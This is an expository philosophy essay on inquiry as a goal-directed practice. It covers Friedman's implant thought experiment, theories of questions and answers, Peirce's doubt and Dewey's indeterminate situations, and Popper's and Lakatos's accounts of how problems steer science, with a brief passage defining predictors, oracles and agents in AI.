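# Inquiry as a goal-directed practice: philosophical accounts of asking, answering and choosing what to find out

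## What is inquiry, and in what senses can it have a goal?

Inquiry is the activity of trying to settle a question. Scientists and detectives do it in their work, and people do it when they look for their keys. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone could look for what virtue is without already knowing what it is. Most modern theorists of knowledge have cared more about the end product, justified belief, than about how people reach it. Falbo's *The Zetetic* describes a revival of interest in the activity itself over roughly the last decade, under the name "zetetic epistemology", from a Greek word for proceeding by inquiry. Most of the philosophers involved call inquiry goal-directed, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

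### A morning with and without inquiry

Jane Friedman, a philosopher at New York University, opens *The Examined Life* (draft, August 2026) with a morning at a conference hotel. She woke up, wondered for a second where she was, and looked around until she knew. She checked the time, her email and the weather, worked out where to get breakfast on the way to the first session, and looked through her bag for a charger she might have left at home. Each question led her to do something, even if only to search her memory. Friedman counts each of these episodes as an inquiry.

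Friedman then introduces Chip, who has a brain implant that detects any question he becomes curious about and, a moment later, adds the answer to what he knows. The implant is never wrong. On the same morning, with the same questions, Chip stays in bed. When he wonders what the weather is like, he learns the answer without looking, remembering, inferring or asking. Friedman concludes that Chip does not inquire, although he is as curious as anyone and knows far more.

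Her reason is that Chip's curiosity never leads him to do anything. *The Interrogative Structure of Inquiry* (Friedman 2026), another draft, gives a fuller account of what is missing. Suppose Friedman wants to find out whether the library has a certain book. She puts on gloves because it is cold, packs her library card, walks there and searches the shelves. She investigates whether the book is there *by* searching the shelves, not by putting on her gloves. She could also have asked the librarian. Friedman treats the search and the conversation as the same kind of act, because in each she makes contact with a source of information and acts to get the answer from it. She calls both "asking", and argues that asking in this wide sense, whether of other people, oneself or the world, is the core of every inquiry. If she had walked to the library and then sat in the lobby, her inquiry would have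 been hollow, and Chip likewise never puts a question to any source.

A second character, Bud, has the same infallible answerer in a wearable device, Buddy, and speaks every question that comes to mind into it. Friedman thinks this is just enough for Bud to count as inquiring.

Christoph Kelp's account offers a way to resist the verdict on Chip. Kelp takes knowledge to be the built-in aim of inquiry, but he also counts the automatic formation of beliefs as inquiry, as when someone sees a book on a table. By that standard, Chip inquires constantly. Guilielmo (2024), in *Inquiry, Questions, and Actions*, replies that inquiry is something people do, whereas "finding out" in this thin sense happens to them. Kelp's own view may not help Chip much either. Guilielmo reports that Kelp denies that a person who uses a "local brainwashing service" to acquire a belief has inquired into the matter, and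 the implant looks much like that service, except that it is always right.

Another objection starts from Friedman's earlier paper, *Zetetic Epistemology* (2020). Friedman described a sequence in which a person opens a question by starting to wonder about it, later begins to investigate it actively, and finally settles it. She allowed that people sometimes settle a question without active investigation, and called the full sequence just one of many ways an inquiry can unfold. On a generous reading, each of Chip's flashes of wonder would then be a very short inquiry. But wondering alone seems too little to count as inquiry. Guilielmo gives the example of a man who asks himself how decaf is made and then does nothing about it, perhaps forever. It would be odd to say that he is inquiring into decaf.

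The operation is harder to deal with, because Chip had the implant put in knowing what it would do. A person who sets up a news alert for a company is arguably looking into that company, even while asleep. Perhaps having the operation was likewise a single inquiry into everything Chip would ever wonder about. The library test counts against this, since it sounds wrong to say that Chip is investigating today's weather by having had surgery last year. But the same kind of sentence sounds less wrong for the news alert, and intuitions about such sentences are not firm.

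Friedman herself raises a different worry. She thinks people can inquire into questions whose answers they already know, so in theory Chip could keep investigating after the implant has taken effect. She replies that Chip knows exactly what he knows and is perfectly certain of it, and that she cannot imagine the state of mind of someone who investigates under those conditions.

Chip may be a borderline case, then, but he illustrates a clear enough distinction between receiving an answer and doing something to get it. Here, "inquiry" will mean activity aimed at settling a question.

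### Questions and their answers

In the hotel room example, the sentence "Is the charger in the bag or at home?" expresses a *question*, and a French speaker could ask the same question in different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* (Cross and Roelofsen 2026) follows the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel in distinguishing a question from the sentence that expresses it and from the act of asking it.

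A *direct answer* is a statement that gives neither more nor less information than the question requests (*Semantics of Questions*). The two direct answers here are "the charger is in the bag" and "the charger is at home". A direct answer can be false. "It isn't in the side pocket" is relevant but gives too little information, and "it's in the bag, next to the passport" gives too much.

A *presupposition* of a question is something that must be true for the question to have a true direct answer. The charger question presupposes that the charger is in one of the two places. If it is in a taxi, neither direct answer is true, and the helpful reply is "neither, you left it in the taxi". Belnap and Steel call this a corrective answer, because it rejects the presupposition and so does not answer the question as posed.

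An *interrogative attitude* is a state of mind that has a question as its object and involves, roughly, wanting to know the answer. Wondering and being curious are the standard examples. Friedman contrasts these attitudes with merely understanding a question. A hotel cleaner who overhears "is the charger in the bag or at home?" understands the question but may not care about the answer.

Many theorists go a step further and identify a question with its possible answers. In the version that the philosopher C. L. Hamblin proposed in 1973, the charger question just *is* the set

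{the charger is in the bag, the charger is at home}.

Asking a question sets up a choice among a set of possible answers, but it is difficult to say what belongs in that set. If someone asks who is coming to dinner, "Paul is coming", "only Paul and Nina are coming" and "some girls from my class are coming" all look like possible answers. Hamblin's theory includes the first and excludes the others, but according to the encyclopedia entry, the grounds for doing so are unclear.

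Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof gave a stricter rule in 1984. They count only exhaustive answers, which tell the whole truth. If Paul and Nina are the only possible guests, there are four such answers: nobody, only Paul, only Nina, and both. Exactly one of these must be true, so the question divides the possibilities into cells that don't overlap and leave nothing out, which mathematicians call a partition. This makes partial progress easy to describe. Learning that Paul is coming eliminates two of the four cells and leaves "only Paul" and "both".

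Partitions handle the charger question less well. The possibility that the charger is in neither place needs its own cell, and the partition treats that cell like any other, although someone who says "neither" is correcting the question. A newer approach, inquisitive semantics, starts from what it takes to *resolve* a question. If "it's in the bag" resolves the question, so does any statement that is at least as informative, such as "it's in the side pocket of the bag". A question's meaning is then a set of statements, and if a statement is in the set, so is every stronger one.

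All of these theories describe what a question is about, but they include no one who wants to know the answer, and they don't rank one question above another. The set for "how many hairs are on this dog?" is as good as the set for "is this drug safe?". Any goal in inquiry must therefore come from something these theories leave out.

### Three things that "goal" can mean

Friedman describes a game show that has all three at once. A contestant wins a million dollars if she correctly says how many jellybeans are in a giant vat, and she can take as long as she likes. She could count the beans or estimate from a sample, but she should obviously ask the man who filled the vat, who knows the number and wouldn't lie about it.

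The *aim* of the contestant's inquiry is to settle how many beans there are. She also ranks the ways of finding out by their reliability and the resources they require. Anything used to rank questions or experiments in this way is a *selection criterion*. Her desire for the money is a *preference over outcomes*, a disposition to bring about some states of the world rather than others.

Philosophers who discuss "the aim of inquiry" mostly have the first of these in mind, and they disagree about what settling a question takes. Kelp says it takes knowledge, and he compares inquiry to chess, where checkmate is the aim of the game itself, whatever a particular player wants from playing. Beddor (2024), in *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, thinks this answer conflicts with the attractive idea that people can know things without being absolutely certain of them. He proposes that inquiry aims to maximise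 the epistemic value of one's credences, or degrees of belief. Smith (2020), in *Simply Finding Answers*, defines inquiry solely by its aim of answering a question, without reference to the inquirer's attitudes. Guilielmo thinks this definition is too broad, because a quiz contestant who has no idea what the capital of Honduras is, and guesses, is trying to answer a question without inquiring into it. On his own account, an inquirer needs questioning attitudes that guide her actions towards an epistemic goal.

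On any of these views, a person can have an aim and a selection criterion but no preference over outcomes. Imagine a clerk who processes parking permit applications from a fixed checklist. He checks whether the address is inside the zone, whether the car is registered there, and whether the applicant has unpaid fines, in that order, and stops at the first failure. If a record is missing, he writes "no record" and goes on to the next item. He opens each file to settle a question, so his work has an aim. The checklist determines which questions he takes up and in what order, so he has a selection criterion. But he has no disposition to make the answers come out one way or the other. He would not alter a record or tip off an applicant about a fine, and he does not care whether the street fills up with cars.

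Guilielmo might hesitate to say that the clerk is inquiring. He says that bungee-jump operators who re-check a harness they already know to be secure are following a code of conduct, not inquiring. The clerk, however, doesn't know whether the car is registered until he looks. He also fits Friedman's broad use of "curiosity", which covers someone who wants an answer only because a task requires it.

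A better objection is that a completed form is also a state of the world, and the clerk seems disposed to bring it about. Whether he is depends on what he does when something gets in the way, such as a locked filing cabinet. If he hunts for the key, badgers his supervisor and finally forces the lock, he has a preference over outcomes, namely for completed forms. If he writes "no record" and moves on, he is only carrying out steps. Both kinds of clerk exist, and we can't tell them apart when the cabinet is open.

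Somebody wrote the checklist, presumably a council that wanted fewer cars on the street. The clerk doesn't need to share that preference because it already shaped the checklist. So an inquirer with no stake in the outcome can use a selection criterion, but it doesn't follow that a good criterion could have arisen without anyone's preferences.

Chip is the opposite of the clerk. He has many preferences over outcomes, since he wants breakfast and may want various things for his friends, but he pursues no inquiry. He cannot even choose among his questions because, as Friedman points out, he has to learn the answer to every one that comes to mind.

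A single act can also combine the aim and the preference. Someone who wonders whether the back door is locked can settle the question by trying the handle or by turning the key. She finds out whether it was already locked only if she tries the handle, but the aim of settling the question does not by itself give her a reason to choose the handle over the key.

### Predictors, oracles and agents

The same distinctions apply to machines, and three terms will be needed for them.

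A *predictor* is a system that returns probabilities for the queries it is given and does not choose queries or actions. A simple example is a weather model that returns a 70 per cent chance of rain for a given town tomorrow. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) calls a predictor "disinterested" if its training gives it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

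An *oracle* is a system that people use only to answer their questions. Bud's device is an oracle. The term applies whatever goes on inside the system, so a predictor can be an oracle, and so could something with plans of its own.

An *agent* acts to bring about some states of the world rather than others. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) break agency down into the actions open to a system, its goal-directedness and its intelligence, and treat each as a matter of degree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly describes a proposed question-answering system as not goal-directed because it does not act to push its environment towards a preferred state.

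Answering a question can require asking others. Bud's device can answer his questions without asking any of its own because it is infallible by stipulation and never has to find anything out. Ordinary answerers do have to find things out. Guilielmo's example is the question of what part Sylvia Ageloff played in the assassination of Trotsky. To answer it, a historian may have to ask about her biography, the layout of Trotsky's house in Mexico and who visited him there. The historian has to choose these smaller questions, and a poor choice could leave the original one unanswered.

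The other question is whether choosing experiments needs a goal, and if so, in which sense. The clerk had a checklist, but an experimenter who must decide what to measure next needs at least a criterion for ranking the options. It is unsettled whether she could have a good criterion without also preferring that the world turn out one way rather than another.

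## Does inquiry start from doubt or from a troubled situation?

The parking clerk gets his questions from a checklist, but most people have to get theirs some other way. The two best-known accounts of how inquiry begins come from American pragmatists, who tried to explain thinking by what it does for creatures that have to act. Charles Sanders Peirce held that inquiry begins when somebody starts to doubt, while John Dewey held that it begins when something goes wrong in what people are doing. Dewey studied logic with Peirce as a graduate student but found it too mathematical and did not pursue it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *John Dewey*.

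### Doubt as an irritant

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce treats belief as a habit that disposes a person to behave in a certain way when the occasion comes, rather than making them act at once. His example is the Assassins, the followers of the Old Man of the Mountain. They rushed to their deaths at his command because they believed that obedience would earn them everlasting happiness, and they would not have done so if they had doubted it.

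For Peirce, doubt is an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and he compares it to the irritation of a nerve and the reflex that follows. Doubt leaves a person without a settled way of acting on the matter, but it also stirs her to do other things until the doubt is gone. Peirce calls this struggle "inquiry", though he admits that the word is sometimes not very apt.

If Peirce is right, nobody can start an inquiry at will. Some philosophers, such as Descartes, had advised people to begin by questioning everything. Peirce replies that phrasing a sentence as a question does not make the mind struggle for a belief, and that "there must be a real and living doubt". A student who writes "Do I have hands?" still uses them without hesitating. For the same reason, Peirce thinks an inquiry needs no indubitable foundations and can start from any propositions that nobody actually doubts.

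This seems too strict for people who ask questions for a living. The clerk feels no unease about whether a car is registered, and looks it up because it is next on the list. Peirce could reply that lacking a belief on the matter is enough for doubt. But then doubt would no longer be an irritation, and Peirce used the irritation to explain why people inquire.

Peirce also concludes that, since inquiry ends when doubt ends, its sole object is "the settlement of opinion". He says that any firm belief satisfies people, whether or not it is true, even if they think they want a true one. And because everyone thinks each of their own beliefs is true, he regards it as a mere tautology to say that they seek a belief they will think true. This argument is weak, because what makes someone stop looking need not be what they were looking for. A collector who unknowingly buys a forged Vermeer is as happy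 as if it were genuine, but he wanted a real Vermeer and will want his money back if he discovers the forgery.

### Four ways to settle an opinion

If people want only a settled opinion, the easiest method is to pick an answer and cling to it, which Peirce calls the method of tenacity. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper, in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce thinks it would be impertinent to call someone who uses this method irrational, since he doesn't propose to be rational. The method fails because he lives among people who disagree with him. In some saner moment it occurs to him that their opinions are as good as his, and he begins to doubt again.

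The method of authority fixes opinion for a whole community. A state or priesthood teaches the approved doctrines to the young, keeps people ignorant of reasons to think otherwise, and terrifies those who dissent. Peirce rates this method far above tenacity and notes that some organised faiths have lasted for a very long time. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Some people will also notice that people in other countries and other centuries have held different doctrines, and that they hold their own only by an accident of upbringing.

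With the a priori method, people talk freely and come to believe whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that produce harmonious chords. Early on, Kepler preferred to fit the spheres to the regular solids. Peirce thinks metaphysicians have never reached a fixed agreement because this method resembles the development of taste, which is always partly a matter of fashion.

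With any of these methods, a person may discover that her belief came from her own whim, her government or the period she lives in. Peirce says that some people, including his reader, will then feel real doubt. To keep doubt away, they need beliefs that depend on "some external permanency", something that their thinking cannot affect. The method of science is based on the assumptions that real things of this kind exist, that they act on our senses in regular ways, and that anyone with enough experience who reasoned well enough about it would reach the same conclusion. It is also the only one of the four methods that a person can follow badly. A scientist can break the rules of her method without noticing, but anything that someone using the method of tenacity does to shut out other views is correct by that method.

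Peirce's case against the first three methods is psychological and historical, and parts of his essay count against it. He expects the method of authority always to govern most people. Science also constantly unsettles opinions, so someone who only wanted to be free of doubt might do better in a small, isolated community with a single religion. In lectures in 1898, Peirce said that belief has no place in science, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that science is the best way to settle belief.

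### Would a pill do?

Suppose a pill could replace any doubt with a firm belief chosen at random. If the only aim of inquiry is to end doubt, taking the pill achieves it as well as running an experiment does, and in less time. The pill resembles the "local brainwashing service" that Kelp does not count as inquiry.

Peirce does not discuss pills that produce belief, but his essay contains an answer to the simplest kind. A woman who wonders whether her well is safe takes such a pill and becomes certain that it is. When she remembers taking it, she sees that her belief comes from something "extraneous to the facts", in Peirce's phrase, and she starts to doubt again.

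A better pill would make her forget that she had taken it, but she would still meet the neighbour who thinks the well is poisoned. If the whole village took the pill, they would have something like Peirce's method of authority, though an occasional traveller could still unsettle their belief. The hard case is a pill that also stops her from ever being troubled by disagreement. Peirce says he does not see what can be said against a man's keeping everything unsettling out of view. The water may make her ill, but Peirce allows that the benefits of a calm faith can outweigh its inconveniences.

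At the end of the essay, Peirce does offer a good reason to refuse even the best pill. He says that a person choosing a method should consider that "he wishes his opinions to coincide with the fact", and that only science gives him reason to expect this. He adds that it is immoral to avoid examining the support for a belief out of fear that the support may be rotten. But this appeals to the wish for truth that he dismissed as a fancy a few pages earlier, and without that wish he has no reason to refuse the pill.

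### Dewey's situations

For Dewey, inquiry starts with trouble in a situation, such as a blocked drain, that taking a pill would not fix. In *Logic* (1938), he argues that inquiry changes things, and contrasts this with a view he traces to the Greeks, on which inquiry only gives someone a better view of what is already there. Matthew Brown's *The Concept of "Situation" in John Dewey's Logic and Philosophy of Science* quotes Dewey's definition of inquiry as "the controlled or directed transformation of an indeterminate situation" into one whose elements form "a unified whole".

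A situation, in this sense, is the whole setting of an activity. Brown's example is a basketball game, whose situation includes the players, the court, the rules and the teams' training. Russell complained in 1939 that he could not see how a situation could be smaller than the universe. Brown replies that a situation includes only what is relevant to the activity. A distant planet exerts a tiny pull on him while he types, but it isn't part of the situation because it makes no difference to his typing. A situation is *indeterminate* when something has thrown the activity into disorder or stopped it.

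Dewey describes a series of steps that lead from an indeterminate situation to a judgement, and a small example can illustrate them. At four on a January morning, a baker with orders to fill by seven finds that her dough has hardly risen. Her situation is indeterminate because she can't carry on as usual but doesn't yet have a definite question.

Her next step is to state a problem. "Why is the dough slow?" and "What can I sell at seven?" are different problems, and she would look at different things depending on which she chose. To state a problem well, she has to identify what is already fixed. Dewey's example is a fire alarm in a crowded hall, where the locations of the exits are fixed. The baker notes that the flour, yeast and recipe are the same as last week, and that somebody left a window open all weekend.

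The window suggests the hypothesis that the dough is too cold. Dewey wants her to work out what this implies before she acts on it. Cold slows yeast without killing it, so a piece of dough in a warm place should rise at about the usual speed, while a piece on the bench should stay flat. If the yeast were dead, neither piece would rise. She tries this with two pieces, and after forty minutes only the warm one has risen. She judges that the cold held the dough back. She shuts the window and moves the trays next to the ovens, and the baking starts again. For Dewey, the inquiry succeeds only when the baking restarts, because until then the situation is still in disorder.

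Brown suggests reading "inquiry" as a word for success, so that someone who stops before the situation is settled has given up rather than completed an unsuccessful inquiry. This reading is strained, because a detective who never solves a case has still conducted an inquiry into it.

The baker's goals changed as she worked. At four she wanted the usual loaves by seven. For a few minutes she suspected the yeast and planned to mix a new batch. After the experiment she could see that the loaves would not be ready before nine, so she decided to fill the early orders with flatbread. Dewey calls such goals *ends-in-view*. They are results that a person foresees and uses to decide what to do next, and she revises them when the facts differ from what she expected, or when reaching them takes more or less than she expected. Kelp's comparison of inquiry to chess doesn't allow for this revision, since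 checkmate remains the goal throughout the game. Dewey also treats statements as tools for reaching an end-in-view. Jennifer Welchman (2002) quotes him as calling them "intermediary means or instruments" for transforming the subject matter. On this view, the statement "the dough is too cold" is a tool the baker uses to get bread made, just as a thermometer is.

### The drill sergeant and the bricklayer

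Russell thought Dewey's definition covered far too much. *RUSSELLING_DEWEY_1946* (2021), a web page of annotated extracts, includes his complaint that the definition needs a supplement to distinguish inquiry from the work of a drill sergeant or a bricklayer. A sergeant turns a crowd of recruits into a platoon and a bricklayer turns a heap of bricks into a wall, so both produce a unified whole under close control. Russell points out that Dewey can't exclude them in the traditional way, by saying that inquiry aims to find out some truth, because Dewey explains truth in terms of inquiry and the definition would be circular.

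Dewey could reply that a heap of bricks, however untidy, isn't an indeterminate situation as long as the bricklayer knows what to do with it. If his wall keeps leaning and he can't tell why, he can't simply carry on building and has to inquire. He will then also need statements he can test, such as "the ground is sinking on the left", which routine bricklaying doesn't require.

The back-door case is harder for Dewey. Turning the key without trying the handle is a controlled action that settles an unsettled situation, but it leaves the question unanswered. Dewey could say that it depends on what the person was doing. If she had heard a noise and was wondering whether someone had got in, turning the key does not resolve the trouble. If she was only on her way to bed, there was nothing more to find out. Even so, it would be odd to call turning the key an inquiry. Dewey can exclude it because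 she tests no statement, but his definition does not mention testing statements, so he would be accepting the addition Russell asked for.

The annotator of Russell's extracts sees no problem with the circle, in which truth is roughly what qualified investigators would converge on after inquiry, and inquiry is the attempt to get there. Russell also worried that if what people ought to assert depends on future events, people with enough power could arrange the future to suit them. He thought that a past event fixes whether Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and that Dewey's theory would let someone who disliked the answer make "no" more satisfactory by arranging later events. The annotator replies that Dewey would have had in mind future events such as the discovery of new evidence.

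That is a fairer reading of Dewey, who had inquired into the past himself when he chaired a commission in Mexico City in 1937 that examined the charges against Trotsky. The commission could change the evidence available, and so whether people could reach a verdict, but not what Trotsky had done. Yet evidence improves a verdict only if it bears on what Trotsky did, so Dewey still seems to need the relation between a belief and a past fact that Russell accused him of removing.

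### Whose trouble is it?

Peirce locates the baker's trouble in her mind, while Dewey locates it in the whole situation, which includes the cold dough, the open window, the orders and the baker herself. Brown notes that in *Logic* Dewey gave up psychological terms such as "perplexities" and wrote about situations instead. A person who doubts when nothing in the situation is unsettled has what Dewey called a "mania of doubting". Peirce would have to say that a hypochondriac starts a real inquiry every time he worries, whereas Dewey could say that he has misjudged his situation. Even for Dewey, though, the trouble isn't wholly outside the inquirer, because, as Brown stresses, a situation is something experienced. It is therefore doubtful whether the bakery was in an indeterminate situation at three o'clock, before anyone had come in.

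An 1896 paper by Dewey suggests a reason for locating the trouble in the situation rather than in the inquirer's mind. In it he criticised psychologists who divided behaviour into separate stimuli and responses, as when a child sees a candle, reaches for it, burns her hand and pulls back. As the entry *John Dewey* explains, he objected that the child was already looking around before the flame caught her eye. Peirce's comparison of doubt to an irritated nerve is open to the same criticism, although Dewey was not writing about Peirce. The baker was already making loaves when her doubt arose, so the flat dough bothered her, whereas someone making flatbread would have seen nothing wrong with it.

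The two accounts also need different goals. Peirce's inquirer aims to settle her opinion, and she must also want a true opinion if she is to turn down the best pill. She wants to be rid of an unpleasant state, but that preference concerns only her own mind. Her doubt gives her no reason to prefer that the well turn out safe rather than poisoned. It also gives her no reason to take up one question before another, except that one may bother her more. Peirce dealt with the choice between questions separately, in his writings on the economy of research.

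On Dewey's account, an inquirer must have a preference about how the world is. The baker's situation is unsettled only because she is trying to make bread, and her inquiry succeeds only once she can make it again. Her preference need not bias her towards one answer. She may not care whether the cause is dead yeast or cold, except that cold is easier to fix. By this standard, the parking clerk's routine checks are not inquiries, because nothing has disrupted his work, even though he is plainly trying to settle questions.

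Dewey's account seems to fit pure science least well, because a scientific question can matter to people whose daily lives do not depend on the answer. Brown, in *John Dewey’s Logic of Science* (2012), describes how Dewey connects pure science to practical needs. Herders needed to know when their animals would breed, and farmers when to sow, so they watched the stars. They built instruments and collected records, and in time these raised new problems, as did the methods they used. An astronomer today may start work because two measurements disagree, and the activity that has gone wrong is astronomy itself. She may want only a theory that fits both measurements, which is a much more limited preference than the baker's. The measurements could also have disagreed for years before anyone compared them, and Karl Popper later argued that problems can exist before anybody notices them.

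## Can problems drive science without anyone's intention?

Karl Popper (1902–1994) is best known for the view that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Like Dewey, he also thought that inquiry starts from problems, but he came to believe that a problem can exist when nobody is in doubt and nobody's activity has gone wrong. If so, problems may partly steer science without anyone intending it.

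### The bucket and the searchlight

Popper once began a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. He tells the story in a later lecture, *Science* (1957), and concludes that the instruction "Observe!" is absurd, because an observer needs a task, an interest or a problem before she can pick anything out. He also describes a man who spent his life writing down everything he could observe and left the notes to the Royal Society as evidence. Popper thinks that observations, unlike beetles, aren't worth collecting in this way.

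Popper attacked what he called the bucket theory of the mind, on which experience enters through the senses and knowledge is whatever accumulates. He compared the mind instead to a searchlight, which shows only what lies in its beam.

His main argument for this is aimed at David Hume, who explained our belief in regularities as a habit produced by repetition. Popper replies that no two events are exactly alike, so one event repeats another only from some point of view, and a creature needs that point of view before it can notice any repetition. He cites some puppies that sniffed a lit cigarette once and a few days later bolted, sneezing, from a rolled piece of white paper. They took the paper for the same thing again, which a human observer would not have done. Popper also considers a machine that learns laws from sequences of coloured counters. He doesn't doubt that engineers could build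 one, but they would first have to decide which counters to treat as alike and which kinds of law the machine could find, much like the council that wrote the parking clerk's checklist.

If every observation depends on an earlier expectation, there must have been a first expectation. Popper compares this to the puzzle about the hen and the egg. Before any hypothesis there were observations, and before those there was "an earlier kind of hypothesis". He traces the series back to inborn responses, such as a newborn baby's "expectation" of being fed, though he doesn't mean that the baby thinks about being fed. On this account, nobody chose the expectations that guided the first observations.

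The argument shows that observation is selective, but not that the selection is always guided by a problem, since a birdwatcher may simply like birds. Eidlin (2011), in *The Method of Problems versus the Method of Topics*, complains about students who keep reading on a subject such as Balkan nationalism without knowing where they are going. These students have a topic but no problem, yet the topic still determines what they read. So people can observe and collect without a problem, even if they do it badly.

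### From one problem to the next

Popper summed up the growth of knowledge in a schema:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

Somebody starts from a problem, P₁, and proposes a tentative theory, TT. People then criticise the theory or test it by experiment, a step called error elimination, EE. This leaves them with a new problem, P₂.

Diller (2011), in *Introduction to the Philosophy of Science*, quotes Popper's example of Henry Ford. Ford's first problem was how to provide transport across the vast distances of the United States, and his tentative theory was that a cheap motor car would do it. After trial and error, this led to a problem he had not set out to create, which was how to provide roads and parking places for all the cars. Popper thinks this is typical. The things people make have unplanned relations to other things, and those relations give rise to new problems.

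The Ford example also shows how loose the schema is. Cheap cars did provide transport, and the traffic problem arose because so many people bought them, not because criticism exposed a mistake in Ford's theory. In science, P₂ more often comes from a failure. Popper proposes to measure an advance by the intellectual gap between the old problem and the new one. Several people may also propose different theories for the same problem, and each theory may leave a different problem behind, so the single line of arrows can branch.

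### Problems that nobody has noticed

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968), Popper distinguishes three "worlds". The first contains physical things, and the second states of mind. The third contains the contents of thought, such as theories, arguments and problems, which can exist whether or not anyone is thinking of them. He says that a table of logarithms printed by a computer would contain knowledge even if nobody ever read it.

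Popper's standard example is arithmetic. People invented the sequence of natural numbers, but they did not decide which of the numbers would be prime. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is about something people made, but they cannot choose whether it is true and cannot easily find out. He concludes that there are problems that no one has understood and perhaps no one ever will.

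For readers who find this too metaphysical, Popper uses the example of a nesting box he was once given for his garden. For some years the birds did not seem to notice it. Then some blue tits inspected it, began to build, and soon gave up. Popper says that the box was part of an objective problem situation for the birds, and that whether it was suitable did not depend on whether any bird ever used it. He goes further and says that animals "and even plants" are problem-solvers. In his view, their organs and behaviour are tentative solutions, and natural selection eliminates the errors.

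These examples differ more than Popper suggests. Suppose two archives each hold a letter by the same eighteenth-century merchant. Both letters bear the same date, one from Lisbon and the other from Hamburg, and nobody has read both. The merchant could not have been in both cities on one day, so there is a problem, and it existed before any historian was puzzled by it. Eidlin, following the philosopher J. N. Hattiangadi, holds that intellectual problems are logical contradictions of this sort. He adds that something can be a problem for one observer and not for another who doesn't share the assumptions behind it. For example, Adam Smith's claim that selfish behaviour can benefit the public surprises only those who thought it must do harm. Problems are therefore relative to assumptions, but they aren't subjective, because given the assumption about the merchant, the letters conflict whether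 or not anyone notices.

The nesting box is an opportunity only because blue tits need somewhere to nest, and it contains no contradiction. The birds don't have to be aware of the need, but without it the box would pose no problem for them. It is also somewhat hard to treat a plant's problem as the same kind of thing as Goldbach's conjecture. Słomski, in *Rola podmiotu w poznaniu w filozofii Karla R. Poppera*, reads Popper as holding that the problems which challenge human minds exist only in the third world. But Popper says that the third world arises together with human language, and plants had trouble with drought long before that. He calls the biological cases "analogues", which suggests that "problem" has two senses, an unanswered question and an obstacle to staying alive.

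### What is left for the inquirer

Suppose a valley becomes drier. Most of the seedlings die, a few with deeper roots survive, and after many generations all the plants there have deep roots. This fits the schema well enough, with drought as the first problem and perhaps the cost of growing long roots as the next. But no plant did anything in order to settle a question. If inquiry is an activity aimed at settling a question, no inquiry took place, even though the drought was a real problem and deep roots solved it.

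Popper himself says that Einstein and an amoeba both use trial and error, but that Einstein consciously looks for his errors. The amoeba dies with its mistaken "theory", whereas a scientist can discard hers and survive.

Although Popper removes the knower from his theory of knowledge, his own description of research also brings back an agent, the inquirer. To show that scientific work is not a matter of knowing or believing, he lists things a scientist does with a proposition, such as trying to understand it, trying to think of alternatives, proposing an experimental test and criticising his latest solution. None of these is a belief, but a person does every one of them on purpose.

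A mathematician also has to choose what to work on. Anyone can produce endless unanswered questions about numbers. The question of how many of the first trillion trillion primes end in 777 has an answer as objective as the answer to Goldbach's conjecture, but hardly anyone would spend a year on it. Popper allows that scientists act on guesses about which line of research will be fruitful, and he is willing to call such a guess a subjective belief. So his account needs a way to select among objective problems, and in this essay he leaves that largely to scientists' hunches.

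### Newton's planets

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked alongside Popper in London, thought that scientists had more than hunches to guide them. Popper had already conceded, in *Science*, that some dogmatism is necessary, because people who accept defeat too easily may never find out that they were nearly right. Lakatos made this dogmatism part of the method. In a 1970 essay, he proposed judging whole *research programmes*, each a series of theories that develop the same basic ideas.

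Each programme has a *hard core* of assumptions that its members have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A *protective belt* of other assumptions surrounds the core, and the members may change these when a prediction fails. Newton's belt includes assumptions about the number of planets and how the atmosphere bends light. The *negative heuristic* is the rule that members must not blame the hard core for a failure. The *positive heuristic* is a plan, usually only partly spelled out, for improving the belt.

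The discovery of Neptune is a simple example of the negative heuristic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, astronomers in the early nineteenth century noticed Uranus straying from the orbit that Newton's theory seemed to predict. They kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Their calculation of that planet's position led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Popper approved because the assumption led to a new prediction that could have failed.

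In that case the astronomers were responding to an anomaly. Lakatos makes the more interesting claim that a good programme supplies problems before any anomaly appears, and he supports it with the way Newton built up his model of the planets.

Newton began with a model of one planet orbiting a fixed sun, treating both as points. He showed that if the planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the force on it must fall off with the square of the distance. But by his third law, the planet pulls the sun as hard as the sun pulls the planet, so the sun can't stay still. In his second model, both bodies move round their common centre of gravity.

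The difference is small but exact. Let *a* be the mean distance between the two bodies and *T* the time of one revolution. As Diller sets it out, Kepler's third law makes *a*³/*T*² the same constant for every planet, while for Newton, in suitable units,

*a*³/*T*² = *M* + *m*,

where *M* is the sun's mass and *m* the planet's. Jupiter has roughly a thousandth of the sun's mass, so its value should be about 0.1 per cent higher than that of a very light planet. That was too small to stand out from the errors in the distances that astronomers then had. Newton moved the sun because his laws required it, and no observation had prompted him.

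Next he added more planets, each attracted by the sun but not by the others. He then replaced the points with balls, because a point with mass would be infinitely dense. This was hard mathematically, since he had to prove that a uniform ball attracts things outside it as if all its mass were at its centre. Lakatos says this difficulty held up the *Principia* for more than a decade. Historians now doubt this, because Newton seems to have arrived at universal gravitation only in the mid-1680s. Newton then considered spinning balls and their wobbles, and after that the planets' pulls on one another. According to Lakatos, he started to look anxiously at the facts only at this stage.

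At each earlier step, Newton could tell what was wrong with his model without looking at the sky. An astronomer who had refuted the first model by observation would have told him nothing new. Lakatos concludes that scientists in a strong programme can list anomalies and put them aside for a while, because they take their next problem from the plan.

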